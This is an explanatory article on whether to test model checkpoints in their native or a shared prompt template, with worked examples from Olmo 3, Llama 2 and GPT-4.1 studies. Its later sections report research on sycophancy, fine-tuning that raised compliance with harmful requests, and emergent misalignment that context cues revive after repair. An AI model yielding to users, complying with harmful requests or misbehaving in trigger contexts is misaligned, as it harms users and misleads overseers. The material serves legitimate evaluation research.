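# Native versus shared prompt templates when comparing model checkpoints

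## Checkpoints, prompt templates and why one lineage can use several

Developers build a large language model in stages, and a few publish a copy of the model from the end of each stage. Researchers compare these copies to find out which stage gave the finished model a particular tendency, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. A language model processes one continuous sequence of text, and the format of the training text usually changes from one stage to the next. Researchers must therefore choose whether to give each copy the format it was trained on or use the same format for all of them, and this choice can change the result.

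### Checkpoints and training stages

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. A lineage is the sequence of checkpoints that leads from one base model to one released model. Many developers release only the last checkpoint or two, so research that compares checkpoints relies on open projects such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the checkpoints from every stage, along with the data and code behind them.

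The base model is the checkpoint after pretraining and before any training as an assistant. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The resulting model continues the text it is given. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of answering. The distinction between base model and assistant has become less clear, though, as Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a late phase of Olmo 3's base training.

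Post-training covers the later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. When a program checks the answers, as it can with maths problems, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Olmo 3 base model is the starting point for three kinds of post-trained model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL.

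A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves, such as yielding to users or refusing requests, rather than a capability. Attributing a disposition to one training stage means claiming that the weight changes during that stage strengthened or weakened it. The evidence is a difference between two checkpoints. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sided with an opinion the user had just stated. The base model did so in 71.6% of scored answers, the SFT checkpoint in 79.6%, the DPO checkpoint in 81.8% and the final checkpoint, after RLVR, in 93.5%. At face value, RL added 11.7 percentage points, more than SFT and DPO combined. This is unusual in their data. Across three benchmarks and three model families, most of the behaviour was in place by the end of SFT.

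Researchers have run the same kind of comparison on other traits. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. They found that the Think route loses 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, while DPO and RL each change it by about 4%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared choices under risk at the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of Olmo 3 and reported no systematic change from DPO or RL.

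### One question rendered three ways

A prompt template is the rule that wraps a message in markers, role labels and default text before it reaches the model. A template that formats a conversation is usually called a chat template. The rendered input is the exact token sequence that a checkpoint receives after the template is applied. The same question can produce quite different rendered inputs under different templates.

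A typical tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns "What is the capital of France?" into seven tokens, six for the words and one for the question mark. The table shows the full token sequence under three templates.

| Position | Plain text | Role tags | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's message | nothing | nothing | special token that opens a turn; "system"; line break; "You are a helpful AI assistant."; special token that closes a turn; line break |
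| Label on the question | "Question"; colon | "User"; colon | special token that opens a turn; "user"; line break |
| The question | its seven tokens | its seven tokens | its seven tokens |
| After the question | line break | line break | special token that closes a turn; line break |
| Cue for the answer | "Answer"; colon | "Assistant"; colon | special token that opens a turn; "assistant"; line break |
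| Thinking block | none | none | in some thinking models, a tag that opens the reasoning |

The plain-text column is the prompt that Yang and colleagues gave to base models when they tested whether a model abandons its answer. A plain-text prompt can be even simpler, with just the opening of a sentence for the model to finish. Role tags are ordinary "User:" and "Assistant:" lines that use no special tokens. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used them to give the same conversations to 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. The chat column follows ChatML, an early OpenAI format that many later formats derive from, with the default system message from the model card of Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*.

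A special token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary that developers reserve for marking structure. It may look like a word between brackets, but the model receives it as one unit. A base model has usually had no training on special tokens, whereas role tags consist of tokens that occur throughout the pretraining data.

The plain and role-tag versions are about a dozen tokens each, and the chat version is more than two dozen, so the question's seven tokens make up barely a quarter of the chat version. Those seven tokens can also differ slightly between templates. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "What" after a colon and a space is a different token from "What" at the start of a line.

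### The parts of a template

Turn markers vary most visibly. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the Olmo checkpoints, illustrates this with two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The Mistral format encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers and leaves the assistant's messages unlabeled. In the Zephyr format, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows with the same conversation, every message has a role marker on its own line before it and an end-of-sequence token after it. The two formats share that token but none of the markers that separate the speakers. Comparing these two models with their base model therefore involves three formats.

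Templates can also use different role names. The usual ones are system, user and assistant, but some templates use "Question" and "Answer", which don't name speakers. The choice probably affects a base model's output, since "Assistant:" resembles a chatbot transcript and "Answer:" resembles a quiz or textbook exercise, and web text contains plenty of each.

The system message holds instructions that come before the user's first message. Many templates insert a default one when the researcher supplies none. A researcher who sends a single question through such a template also sends the checkpoint a sentence or more about what the model is and how it should behave, which is awkward in a study of behaviour.

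Templates also differ in how they open the assistant's turn. ChatML-style templates can end with a marker and the word "assistant". Hugging Face warns that without this ending, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The Mistral format doesn't need it because the closing instruction marker serves the same purpose. Researchers can also write the first words of the answer, which is called prefilling. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) prefilled "Answer:" in the assistant's turn so that their chat format ended in the same text as their base-model format.

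Templates for models that reason in writing have one more part, the thinking block, which is text between an opening and a closing tag. A template can leave the block open, so that the model starts by reasoning. It can also supply an empty block, so that the model goes straight to the answer, or leave out the tags. Karouzos and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints an empty block. With the weights unchanged, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, while the variety of the answers hardly changed.

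### Why one lineage has several templates

Base models usually come without a chat template, because pretraining doesn't need one. Developers first choose a template for SFT and use it to format all their example conversations. A format change between the base model and the SFT checkpoint is therefore almost unavoidable.

Later changes are less orderly. Developers revise the default system message between stages, as Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid* records for Olmo 3. They also switch between thinking and direct answers, sometimes within one lineage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Olmo 3 Instruct model was trained from the Think model's SFT checkpoint on examples with the reasoning removed. Its weights were therefore trained first on plain text, then on a format with reasoning, and then on one without it.

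A model can even have one template for training and another for use. SFT normally trains the model only on the answer, so if the tag that opens the thinking block belongs to the prompt, the model never learns to produce it. Ai2 therefore formats the SFT data for its newer thinking models with a template that omits the tag, so that the tag is part of the answer and the model learns it. For evaluation and later training stages, Ai2 uses a template that supplies the tag. The full token sequence is the same in both cases, but if a researcher copies the SFT template into an experiment, the model has to open the block itself.

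### Native and shared templates

A checkpoint's native template is the format used in its most recent training, which for a base model is usually plain text. A shared template is one format that a researcher uses for every checkpoint in a comparison. An input is off-distribution for a checkpoint when it is unlike the inputs the checkpoint was trained on, and the checkpoint's behaviour on such an input may reflect unfamiliarity. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* warns that using a format other than the training format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", meaning that the model does worse but no error message appears.

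Mixing prompt formats can hide similarities between related models. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports an example from a neighbouring problem, testing whether two models descend from the same source. One existing method compares the models' next-token predictions. When completion-style checkpoints received raw text and chat models received their own templates, the method scored 0.556 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of related from unrelated pairs. When every model received raw text, the score rose to 0.988. The size of this effect may not carry over to comparisons of dispositions, because next-token agreement can be more sensitive to wording than a disposition is.

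Studies disagree about the stage of training at which models develop sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yao and colleagues cite studies that variously trace it to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference optimization, and note that researchers put base models into conversation in different ways. They found that base models largely keep their answer when a user merely objects, whereas Huang and Cai found that in most lineages models already gave way under pressure before post-training. Differences in format cannot fully explain this conflict, because Huang and Cai also wrote the model's first answer for it, while Yao and colleagues let the model give its own.

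Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training stage made a model more likely to give in to users. With native templates, each checkpoint is tested in a format like the one it was trained on, but wherever the template changes between checkpoints, the input changes along with the weights. In the rebuttal test of Yang and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 78.4% of the time as a base model prompted in plain text, and 60.5% of the time after SFT, when it was prompted with a chat template. The drop of 17.9 points could come from the training, the template, or both. With a shared template, only the weights differ, but the format may be off-distribution for some of the checkpoints. A chat template gives the base model tokens it never learned, and plain text takes the chat model out of the format in which it learned to behave as an assistant. A difference between their scores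 could then come mostly from the unfamiliar format rather than from how readily each model yields.

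## Turning an attribution question into a comparison

To find out how much of the 17.9-point drop in Olmo 3 7B came from the weights, a researcher has to test each checkpoint with each template. Several different quantities calculated from those scores could be called "the effect of SFT".

### Four rates and the differences between them

Let m(c,t) be the rate of any countable behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer or refusing a request, when checkpoint c receives its prompts in template t. The questions, sampling settings and scoring stay fixed. Let A be the earlier checkpoint, with native template a, and B the later one, with native template b. In the example above, A is the base model, a is plain text, B is the SFT checkpoint and b is its chat template.

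The native contrast compares each checkpoint in its own template:

m(B,b) − m(A,a)

A shared contrast compares both checkpoints in one template, and there are two obvious candidates for that template:

shared contrast under a: m(B,a) − m(A,a)

shared contrast under b: m(B,b) − m(A,b)

The template effect in a checkpoint c is m(c,b) − m(c,a), the change in its behaviour when only the template changes.

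To relate these quantities, take the native contrast, subtract m(B,a) and add it back:

m(B,b) − m(A,a) = [m(B,a) − m(A,a)] + [m(B,b) − m(B,a)]

The first bracket is the shared contrast under a, and the second is the template effect in the later checkpoint. This split amounts to changing the weights first and the template afterwards. Changing the template first means going through m(A,b) instead:

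m(B,b) − m(A,a) = [m(B,b) − m(A,b)] + [m(A,b) − m(A,a)]

Now the first bracket is the shared contrast under b, and the second is the template effect in the earlier checkpoint. Both equations are exact, but they usually give the weights different shares of the same total. The gap between the two shares is the interaction:

interaction = [m(B,b) − m(A,b)] − [m(B,a) − m(A,a)]

Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's template effect from the later one's gives the same number. If the interaction is zero, the two splits agree. Otherwise, a statement like "15 points came from the weights" has two possible meanings, and the researcher has to name the template.

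Demographers ran into this ambiguity long ago. One population can have a higher death rate than another because its members die more often at each age or because more of them are old. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes two methods that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for dividing such a difference. One lists the interaction as a third component. The other averages the weights of the two populations, so that two components add up to the whole difference. Applied to checkpoints, averaging assigns half of the interaction to the model weights and half to the template. But the averaged effect may not occur in either template. If a training stage changes a behaviour by 40 points in one template and not at all in the other, the average is 20 points.

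Researchers in causal inference have names for the two shared contrasts. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* covers exposures that affect an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. If training is the exposure and the template is the mediator, the shared contrast under a is the "pure natural direct effect" and the shared contrast under b is the "total natural direct effect". Medical researchers can only estimate these effects, because nobody can observe a patient who has taken a drug but whose body has responded as if they hadn't. With open weights, the equivalent is easy to observe by running checkpoint B in template a.

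None of this matters when a and b are the same, because the native contrast is then a shared contrast. In many comparisons between SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints, a and b are nearly the same.

### Three questions about a training stage

Someone who wants to know what changed for users of the released system needs the native contrast, because users receive the template and weights together and have no reason to care which is responsible. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, based their main comparison of base and post-trained models on native formats because this was "the most natural deployment condition". That reasoning works well for two successive chat releases but is weaker for a base model, which few people use as an assistant and which has no single native prompt. A bare question and a "Question: … Answer:" layout are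 both plain text, so the native contrast depends on which one the researcher picked.

A claim about what the weights do differently needs identical input, and therefore a shared contrast. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the effect of a training stage as the difference between the final model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have had without that stage's updates, with both scored on the same input x. For the last stage, the model without those updates is the previous checkpoint, so the definition reduces to a shared contrast. For an earlier stage it doesn't, because the hypothetical model still goes through all the later stages. Comparing the base and SFT checkpoints measures the effect of SFT when it finished, which later DPO or RL may have strengthened or undone.

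The definition requires x to be the same on both sides but doesn't specify its template, so there are as many shared contrasts as templates. Sometimes these contrasts agree closely enough that the choice of template doesn't matter. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models followed a reference ordering more closely than their base models did, both in plain text and in the chat template, although two of the instruct models had much larger margins in the chat template. Shapira's team ran all four combinations of model and template, found the same direction in both shared formats, and concluded that the effect was in the weights.

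Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, defines the same differences for a model's internal activations and labels the native contrast "naive" because it mixes the effects of training and formatting. Shapira and Nakamura disagree less than their labels suggest, since a native contrast is a good measure of a change in product even though it is a poor measure of a change in weights.

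The third question is whether a stage created a behaviour or tied it to a template. The answer depends on the pattern of all four rates, so no single contrast can answer it. In each row of the table below, the earlier checkpoint shows the behaviour in 10% of answers in template a, and the later one shows it in 50% in template b, so the native contrast is always 40 points. The other two rates are invented.

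| Hypothetical case | Earlier checkpoint in b | Later checkpoint in a | Shared contrast under a | Shared contrast under b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stage raised the behaviour in both templates | 10% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Template b raises the behaviour in both checkpoints | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stage tied the behaviour to template b | 10% | 10% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Either the stage or template b is enough | 50% | 50% | 40 | 0 | −40 |

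The row in which the stage tied the behaviour to template b resembles an example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two act together against a disease. Neither has any effect without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers. Likewise, neither the new weights nor the new template changes anything alone in that row, and the whole 40 points comes from their interaction.

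Fine-tuning can produce something close to this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) includes tests of GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. When a question about gender roles was formatted as a Flask web application template, similar to some of the training contexts, the models gave misaligned answers clearly more often than in the original evaluation.

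In the last row, the earlier checkpoint already showed the behaviour in template b, so the stage only made it appear without that template. Someone who tested only plain text would find a shared contrast of 40 points and wrongly conclude that the stage created the behaviour.

### Is learning the template part of the treatment?

When a training stage teaches a model both a format and a way of behaving in that format, it isn't obvious whether to count the format as part of what the stage did. Causal inference has a general version of this problem. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", a treatment that can last for weeks or months, be exclusive or supplemented, and involve the breast or a bottle. An estimate of its effect is hard to interpret until someone specifies the version. "SFT" is similarly ambiguous, because it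 can mean a set of weight updates or those updates together with the template the developer introduced at the same time.

The case for treating the template as a nuisance is strongest for its default text, because a developer can rewrite a default system message without any training. If the rewrite makes the released model less likely to give in to users, the native contrast changes even though the weights haven't. That change shouldn't count as evidence about what RL did to a disposition.

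The opposing argument is that SFT teaches the model to associate the special token that opens an assistant turn with answering politely, declining some requests and describing itself as an AI. These associations are in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so a researcher who removes the chat template to make the comparison fair may miss most of what SFT changed.

Both arguments are right, because one is about the template's text, which could influence any checkpoint that can process it, and the other is about the model's learned response to that text. The template effect in the earlier checkpoint, m(A,b) − m(A,a), is the text's effect on weights not yet trained on it. Subtracting this effect from the native contrast leaves the shared contrast under b, which includes the learned response that the shared contrast under a leaves out. The shared contrast under b is therefore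 the better choice for someone who regards learning the template as part of the treatment but doesn't want to count the wording of a system message.

The weak point is m(A,b), because the earlier checkpoint may never have been trained on format b. If it can't process the format, the shared contrast under b also includes a gain in the ability to do so, which isn't evidence of a change in disposition. This problem is usually smaller for RL, because an SFT or DPO checkpoint has already been trained on the chat format, so both checkpoints can be compared in the template that users receive. RL that starts directly from a base model is an exception.

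### Disclaimers and claims of experience in eight model pairs

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measures three of the four rates for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". It compares eight base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with their instruct versions: three Llama models, three Qwen 2.5 models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The base models received plain text, and the instruct models received both plain text and their own chat templates.

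The forty prompts were divided into four groups of ten. One group invited the model to talk about itself, for instance by describing the computation happening as it wrote its response. Another presented unusual situations, such as an alien species with no concept of software asking the model what it is. A third let the model write anything, and the last asked factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works. Maczan sampled ten answers of up to 500 tokens for every prompt, model and condition, 9,600 in all. The rates below are for the prompts that invited self-reference, with 800 answers per condition.

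Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, meaning a denial or limitation of the model's own inner experience or capabilities, and whether it contained a claim of experience, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". An answer could contain both or neither.

| Behaviour | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat template | Native contrast | Shared contrast in plain text | Template effect in instruct model |
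|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% | +41 | +24 | +17 |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% | −4.5 | +9.5 | −14 |

For disclaimers, the difference between the models under native templates is 41 points. Of these, 24 appear when both models get the same input, and the other 17 appear when the instruct model also gets its template. By this split, comparing the models only under native templates would give the right direction but overstate the change in the weights by about 70%.

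With native templates, post-training seems to have made the models less likely to claim feelings, but in plain text it seems to have made them almost three times as likely to. Both results are correct. The released assistants make fewer such claims than base models do in plain text, and the instruct weights produce more of them than the base weights when both receive the same plain text. A statement such as "post-training suppresses claims of experience" is wrong because it leaves out the template.

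Part of the rise in plain text may come from the models talking more about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average strength of self-reference in plain text was 0.72 for the base models and 1.27 for the instruct models. It reached 1.90 for the instruct models in the chat template. For factual questions, it stayed near zero in every condition. When more answers are about the model itself, more of them can contain disclaimers or claims of experience. Another of Maczan's experiments is evidence against the idea that disclaimers crowd out claims of experience in the chat template. Altering the activations of three instruct models to suppress disclaimers left claims of experience mostly unchanged.

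Removing the chat template changed all eight instruct models in the same direction, so the template matters. But Maczan's conclusion that it works like a switch between two voices is too strong for disclaimers, because the instruct models still disclaimed in 36% of their plain-text answers, three times the base models' rate. The effect also varies by model. Adding the template raised disclaimers by 12 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B, 19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 23 in Gemma 2 9B.

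The measurements are more reliable for disclaimers than for claims of experience. To check the judge, Maczan labelled 87 answers by hand and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 1.00 for disclaimers and 0.88 for the strength of self-reference. Maczan gives no figure for claims of experience, the category in which the two contrasts have opposite signs. The counts in that category are also small. A rate of 5.5% is about 44 of 800 answers, and 1% is about eight. Since each prompt contributes 80 answers per condition, one or two unusual prompts could account for much of the 4.5-point fall. The rise in plain text, from about 44 answers to 120, rests on more answers.

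Maczan acknowledges that the study used only one judge, that its results depend on how representative its ten hand-written prompts are, and that larger and closed models remain untested. The study also treats everything between the base model and the instruct model as one step, so it can't show whether SFT, preference training or RL was responsible.

### What the missing fourth cell leaves open

Maczan didn't run the base models in the chat template. Without their rate in that template, we can calculate only one of the two splits, and the interaction remains unknown. For disclaimers, the table uses two hypothetical values for the missing rate.

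| Base model in the chat template (hypothetical) | Shared contrast in the chat template | Template effect in the base model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 41 | 0 | +17 |
| 45% | 8 | 33 | −16 |

If the true rate were 12%, the template would make no difference to the base models. All 41 points would depend on post-training, including the 17 that the first split assigned to the template, because the models would have learned their response to the template during post-training. If the rate were 45%, a base model would already disclaim frequently when its input looked like a chatbot conversation. Post-training would add just 8 points in that format, and its main effect would be to extend the habit to plain text. Both possibilities fit Maczan's three published rates exactly. The interaction is zero only if the missing rate is 29%.

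*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a study of what language models say about their own minds, contains some evidence for each explanation. Šekrst counted phrases in training data for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. "As an AI language model" occurred about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the SFT data and 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for the pretraining data, which makes a high rate in the base model seem unlikely. Yet the base model could write as an AI when the context was suitable. Of the passages in which it referred to itself as an AI, 74% continued a story about a chatbot, although such stories made up only a fifth of the prompts. A chat template with a system message about a helpful assistant might well have a similar effect.

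For claims of experience, we can limit the possible size of the shared contrast in the chat template without knowing the base models' rate there. That rate can't be lower than zero and the instruct models' rate is 1%, so the contrast is at most +1 point. In plain text it is +9.5 points. The two shared contrasts therefore differ by at least 8.5 points, and post-training can't have had the same effect in both formats. This conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. Measured as an odds ratio, the effect would be the same in both formats if the base models made such claims in about 0.3% of their answers in the chat template.

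Running the missing condition doesn't always produce a usable number. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base responded to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish, so the study had to test the base model in plain text and the instruct model in its chat template. The study acknowledges that this mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. For a cleaner comparison, it suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matched instruction format. A judge would find no disclaimers in gibberish, but recording that as a 0% rate would give a shared contrast of 53 points for Maczan's data and make post-training look responsible for the whole difference. The zero would only mean that the base model couldn't process the prompt format.

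### Comparing post-trained checkpoints with each other

The gap closes when both checkpoints have learned a chat format. Šekrst asked OLMo 2 1B ten questions, most of them about inner life, such as "Are you conscious?", and sampled 25 answers to each. The table gives the share of answers classified as assertions by text patterns, meaning they contained wording like "yes" or "I feel" and matched no pattern for hedging or denial. The last column shows the released model, which went through RLVR after DPO.

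| Template | Base | SFT | DPO | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Chat template | not run | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

Between the base model and the released model, these figures only just repeat the reversal in Maczan's data. The native contrast is a fall of 22 points, while the shared contrast in plain text is a rise of 2.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

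The answer is clearer for the DPO step because all four rates are available. Assertions fell by 12.8 points in the chat template and by 1.2 points in plain text. DPO seems to have discouraged the model from claiming an inner life mainly when it was answering as an assistant, as expected of a behaviour tied to a template. But plain text is off-distribution for a chat-trained model, and the unfamiliar input could have hidden some of DPO's effect. Šekrst therefore treats the plain-text runs as a bound on how much the format contributes, not as a measurement of training by itself.

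Across the RL step, assertions fell by 4.4 points in the chat template and rose by 6.4 points in plain text. With 250 answers per rate, differences of that size could easily be chance, so these data don't show that RL changed the disposition in either format.

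## Giving each checkpoint the template it was trained on

The easiest way to compare checkpoints is to load each one with the template stored alongside its weights. This tests the released model in the format people use and avoids giving it unfamiliar input. It can also reveal behaviour that appears only when a prompt looks like the training data.

A model can write quite differently without its chat template. In an experiment in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models each wrote 50 answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." With chat templates, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, the same models also used mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. The researchers left chat templates out of their other experiments because they wanted to see what models write when almost nothing constrains them. That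 choice suits their question, but a study of how repetitive chatbots are would underestimate the repetition if it did the same, because users get the version with the template.

### Learning that doesn't carry over to other formats

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of prompt format on Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, separately in each of five templates, and tested each resulting model in all five. Two templates were plain text, one minimal and one in the instruction layout of the Alpaca fine-tuning dataset. The other three put the question between Llama 2's instruction markers. Of these, plain chat added nothing else, Alpaca chat added Alpaca's layout, and safety chat added the safety message Meta recommended for the model.

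The models fine-tuned in Alpaca's text layout gave the most misleading results. Their accuracy rose from 9.1% to 34.0% in that layout but fell from 15.3% to 6.1% in minimal plain text. A researcher who picked plain text as the shared template would have concluded that fine-tuning on maths made the model worse at it. Testing in an unfamiliar format doesn't always have this effect, since the model improved in all five templates after fine-tuning in minimal plain text, plain chat or safety chat.

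Safety also depended on the template. GSM8K contains no harmful requests, yet fine-tuning on it made the model more likely to comply with them. Lyu and colleagues sent each model 400 direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of requests whose answers scored 5 under each of the three chat templates, averaged over three training runs.

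| Template during fine-tuning | Tested in plain chat | Tested in Alpaca chat | Tested in safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety chat | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each column, the highest rate belongs to the model fine-tuned with the template used in the test. Someone who tested every model in safety chat because Meta recommends it would have found that fine-tuning in Alpaca chat raised compliance with harmful requests by one percentage point. In Alpaca chat, the increase was almost 42 points. The shared comparison in safety chat is correct, but it misses nearly all of this fine-tuning's effect on the model's refusals.

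Lyu and colleagues had suspected that a model could pick up a habit of following harmful instructions even from harmless data, and that the training template would be likely to trigger the habit. But a model isn't always least safe in the template it was fine-tuned in. The model fine-tuned in plain chat complied with 11% of harmful requests there and 20.5% in Alpaca chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also fine-tuned on GSM8K, broke the column pattern as well. In plain chat, the versions fine-tuned in Alpaca chat and safety chat complied with 30.5% and 36.25% of harmful requests, compared with 22.75% for the version fine-tuned in plain chat.

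These experiments led to the practical advice to fine-tune without a safety message and add one when the model goes into use. Llama 2-Chat fine-tuned in plain chat complied with only about 1% of harmful requests in safety chat, and it still solved 30% of the maths problems there, compared with 33.4% in plain chat. A developer who follows this advice uses different templates for training and deployment, which usually share one. The native template, meaning the format of the most recent training, is then plain chat, but users only get safety chat. Testing in plain chat would show how fine-tuning affected refusals, while testing in safety chat would show what users are exposed to. So the two reasons for using native templates, that they describe the system in use and that they bring out format-dependent behaviour, can lead to different choices of template for the same model.

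The content of a prompt can have a similar effect to its template. When Lyu and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the maths data, compliance with the 400 direct requests fell to 2.5% or less wherever the training and test templates matched. But compliance with 100 harmful requests that began like a maths problem was between 12% and 14%, compared with between 0% and 4% before any fine-tuning.

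### Behaviour tied to the training context

More recent work has found the same kind of dependence in misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code could praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, Betley and colleagues also noticed that the effect was stronger when the questions came in a coding context.

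In the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With no system message, the two models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With the same mixture and a system message asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

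*Conditional misalignment* also describes an attempt to repair a damaged model by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Without the coding message, misaligned answers from GPT-4o almost disappeared. With it, they were about ten times as common but still rare, at 0.41%. Comparing the damaged and repaired checkpoints in ordinary chat would therefore make the repair look slightly more complete than it was. The paper also cites a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that was still misaligned in some contexts after they trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

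In these experiments, the ordinary chat prompts already used the models' own chat format but lacked the code-like layout that the insecure examples shared. Testing with the native template can therefore miss a behaviour that depends on the training context, because the template is only one of the features that the training prompts share.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain the dependence as a spurious correlation. If every medical question in the training data comes with bad advice and every other question with a good answer, the model can learn to respond to the medical context instead of the request. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on bad security, legal and medical advice. Adding general examples of good behaviour to the training data reduced the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. But adding one sentence before the question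 about the user's situation in the relevant field brought the rate back up to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

To test their explanation, Mai and Kaczér broke the correlation. They replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence from the fine-tuning prompts to each copy. The rates after a cue fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Copies without an added sentence made no real difference, which rules out repetition as the cause of the drop. Adding sentences from everyday conversations instead produced about three quarters of the improvement, so much of the problem was that the model had never seen a good answer after any description of a user's situation.

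Mai and Kaczér used topics as cues, so extending their explanation to chat templates is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. In SFT, the examples of assistant behaviour normally all use the same template, so the data contains no examples of that behaviour without it. A disposition that a model learns this way could therefore depend on the template.

Reinforcement learning might create weaker ties of this sort, because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's. *Conditional misalignment* reports an approximate test, in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on bad answers with a system message that presented such answers as expected. When the evaluation used the same message, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Using self-written examples also helped DeepSeek-V3.1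 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. All of this was supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about RL.

The exact percentages above may not carry over to other datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced emergent misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

What a model learns in fine-tuning can also survive a change of prompt. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers used a single prompt template to train 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt. They then tested variations that added an unrelated sentence about the weather before the prompt, turned it into a question, or rewrote it as structured data. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned versions did better with their worst wording than the original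 did with its best. Rewording is a milder change than removing a chat template, and drawing random numbers is a capability, but the result shows that training on one template doesn't by itself tie what a model learns to that template.

### One template for each pair of checkpoints

A study of several models can use native templates and still keep the template the same for both checkpoints in a pair. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) did this in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* with four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. They used RL to train each one as a seller in negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms. Their "base" models are the instruction-tuned versions before this training, so both checkpoints in each pair had already been trained on a chat format.

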